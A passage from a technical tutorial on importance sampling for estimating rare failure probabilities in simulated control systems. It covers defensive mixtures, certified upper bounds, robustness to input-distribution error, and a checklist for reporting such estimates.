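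For a flat boundary, a normal proposal with the same mean and covariance as the true failures needs a number of runs that grows only slowly as failures become rarer. But the failures lie in a thin layer just beyond the boundary, so the proposal is very narrow in that direction. Failures far beyond the boundary then get enormous weights, and the estimate has infinite variance. Beh and colleagues conjecture that crude Monte Carlo may converge faster once there are enough runs for both methods to converge. The conjecture concerns versions of the cross-entropy method that fit a covariance, but not a simple shift that keeps the original variance, for which the weights of failures are bounded. For a flat boundary, the second moment is infinite if the fitted variance across the boundary is less than half the original variance.

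### Keeping a share of the true distribution

A *defensive mixture* is a proposal that draws a share ε of its runs from the true distribution, as Wang and Rhee's does for heavy tails. No weight can then exceed 1/ε, so the relative second moment is at most 1/(εp) and the variance is finite. With ε = 10%, the mixture needs at most about ten times as many runs as crude Monte Carlo, even if the tilt is completely wrong. If the tilt is good, the mixture needs only slightly more runs than the tilt alone.

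The cap also limits the effect of an unexpected failure. With the 10% mixture, a drought has a weight of at most 10 instead of tens of billions, so in a study of 1,000 runs, one drought adds at most 0.01 to the estimate. An addition of 0.01 is still far above the true probability of 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, but the largest-weight check would flag the drought.

The cap does not help find missed modes. With ε = 10%, a mode that the tilt never reaches appears only a tenth as often as it would in crude simulation.

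### Upper bounds that hold with stated confidence

When the purpose is to show that a system is safe enough, an upper bound on p may be more useful than an estimate. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from a defensive mixture. They start with a set of initial states from which a simplified model predicts that a controller will meet its specification. They then use a more accurate simulator to bound the probability that it won't. With confidence 1 − β,

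p ≤ p̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3ε(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the estimate, N the number of runs and V the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound holds for every N, without a normal approximation. It requires independent runs from a proposal chosen beforehand, known densities for the true distribution and the proposal, and correct failure labels. It does not require the proposal to have found every failure mode.

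That generality limits how small the bound can be. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 8.6/(εN), even if the proposal is perfect. With ε = 10%, certifying that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes at least 86 million runs, whereas a crude simulation that produces no failures needs only 3 million. Any bound that assumes nothing about where the failures lie has a similar limit. If only the runs drawn from the true distribution can reach a failure mode, the study has more than a 5% chance of missing it when the mode's probability is below about 3/(εN).

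Dietrich and colleagues test the bound at failure rates near 1%. For a simulated quadrotor, they report an upper bound of 1.38% from a million runs, compared with 1.43% from crude simulation and a reference value of about 1.37%. In a braking test with two cars, the gap between the bound and the true value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the crude bound shrank in proportion to 1/√N. These gains do not extend to a one-in-a-million risk, where the last term dominates.

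Bai and colleagues use almost the same formula for a wider confidence interval. In their random-walk example, the ordinary 95% interval sometimes contained the true value only 89% of the time. The wider interval contained it at least 98.8% of the time and was 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide. However, their limit on the weights covers only the failure modes included in the proposal, so the wider interval does not protect against a large missed mode.

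Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, the method of Arief and colleagues, can in principle bound much smaller probabilities because it assumes more about the failures. It works in two stages:

1. Collect safe and failed runs with any black-box method, such as cross-entropy or splitting. Train a neural network to separate them, then expand the region it classifies as failure until everything outside is safe according to the assumption below.
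2. Find the dominating points of this enlarged region, and estimate its probability with a mixture of tilts towards all of them.

The enlarged region contains every true failure, so its probability is an upper bound on p. The number of runs in the second stage needs to grow only as a power of log(1/p). If the network is poor, the region is too large and the bound is loose but still valid.

The method assumes normal or similarly light-tailed inputs and *orthogonal monotonicity*, which roughly means that increasing any input never turns a failure into a safe run. If one run is safe, every run with smaller values of all inputs is safe too, so the method can rule out failures it has never simulated. The reservoir has this property if only floods count as failures, but not if droughts also count, because a larger shock can prevent a drought. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold in the example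 where an analyst would most need it, and the analyst has to justify the assumption from knowledge of the system.

### Errors in the simulator

These checks and bounds apply only to p as the simulator defines it. If the reservoir's real shocks have a standard deviation of 1.05 instead of the simulator's 1, the real flood probability is 2.2 times the simulator's. With 64 shocks and a threshold of 64, the same 5% error makes the real probability about 20 times the simulator's.

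The analyst can often test such alternatives without new simulations, by replacing the true density in each weight with the alternative density. The analyst then has to recalculate the effective sample size, because the old proposal may suit the new distribution poorly.

Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, calculate the highest failure probability under any input distribution within a chosen distance δ of the assumed one. The *2-Wasserstein distance* is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The worst case moves near misses into the failure region, starting with the closest, until it reaches the limit. Its probability equals the assumed distribution's probability of an enlarged event, which includes every input within some distance u of a failure. The number u satisfies

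average of d², counting only inputs with d ≤ u, = δ²,

where d is an input's distance from the nearest failure.

For the flood-only reservoir with δ = 0.01, the enlarged event begins at a final level of about 13.3 instead of 16. The worst-case probability is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, about 14 times the original. With 64 shocks and a threshold of 64, it is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, compared with an original probability of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Ahn and colleagues prove that as the distance r to the nearest failure grows, the worst-case probability falls no faster than about δ²/r². The original probability falls roughly as exp(−r²/2). For very rare events, uncertainty about the inputs can therefore matter far more than sampling error.

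The worst case may be too pessimistic, since it can move a tiny share of inputs by several standard deviations in the most harmful way. The result also depends on δ, which the analyst has to justify. Ahn and colleagues propose an importance sampling method that estimates u and the worst-case probability from the same samples, and prove that its relative error vanishes as the event becomes rarer. Their proof covers normally distributed inputs and convex failure sets, in which every point on a straight line between two failures is also a failure. A set containing both floods and droughts is not convex. The method also needs the distance from any input to the nearest failure, which a black-box simulator doesn't provide. Changing the input distribution can't account for errors in the simulated dynamics or in the rule that labels failures, so checking for those errors requires comparison with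 the real system.

### What to report

A report of a rare-event estimate should state:

- the policy, the time horizon, the exact definition of failure, and the source of the disturbance distribution;
- the estimate with its interval, and the accuracy the study aimed for, since being within 10% is much harder than being within a factor of ten;
- which inputs the proposal tilts, in which states and by how much, and how the analyst found the direction;
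- the number of runs used for training and for the final estimate, and whether the final runs were new;
- the number of failures, the largest share of the weight, the effective sample size, and the results of every repeated study;
- the contribution of each known failure mode, and how the analyst searched for others;
- the weights that known failures from other sources would have under the proposal;
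- the number of crude runs, the failures among them, and the resulting upper bound;
- the assumptions behind any guaranteed bound, and the evidence for each;
- how the estimate changes under other plausible input distributions, and how well the simulator matches the real system.
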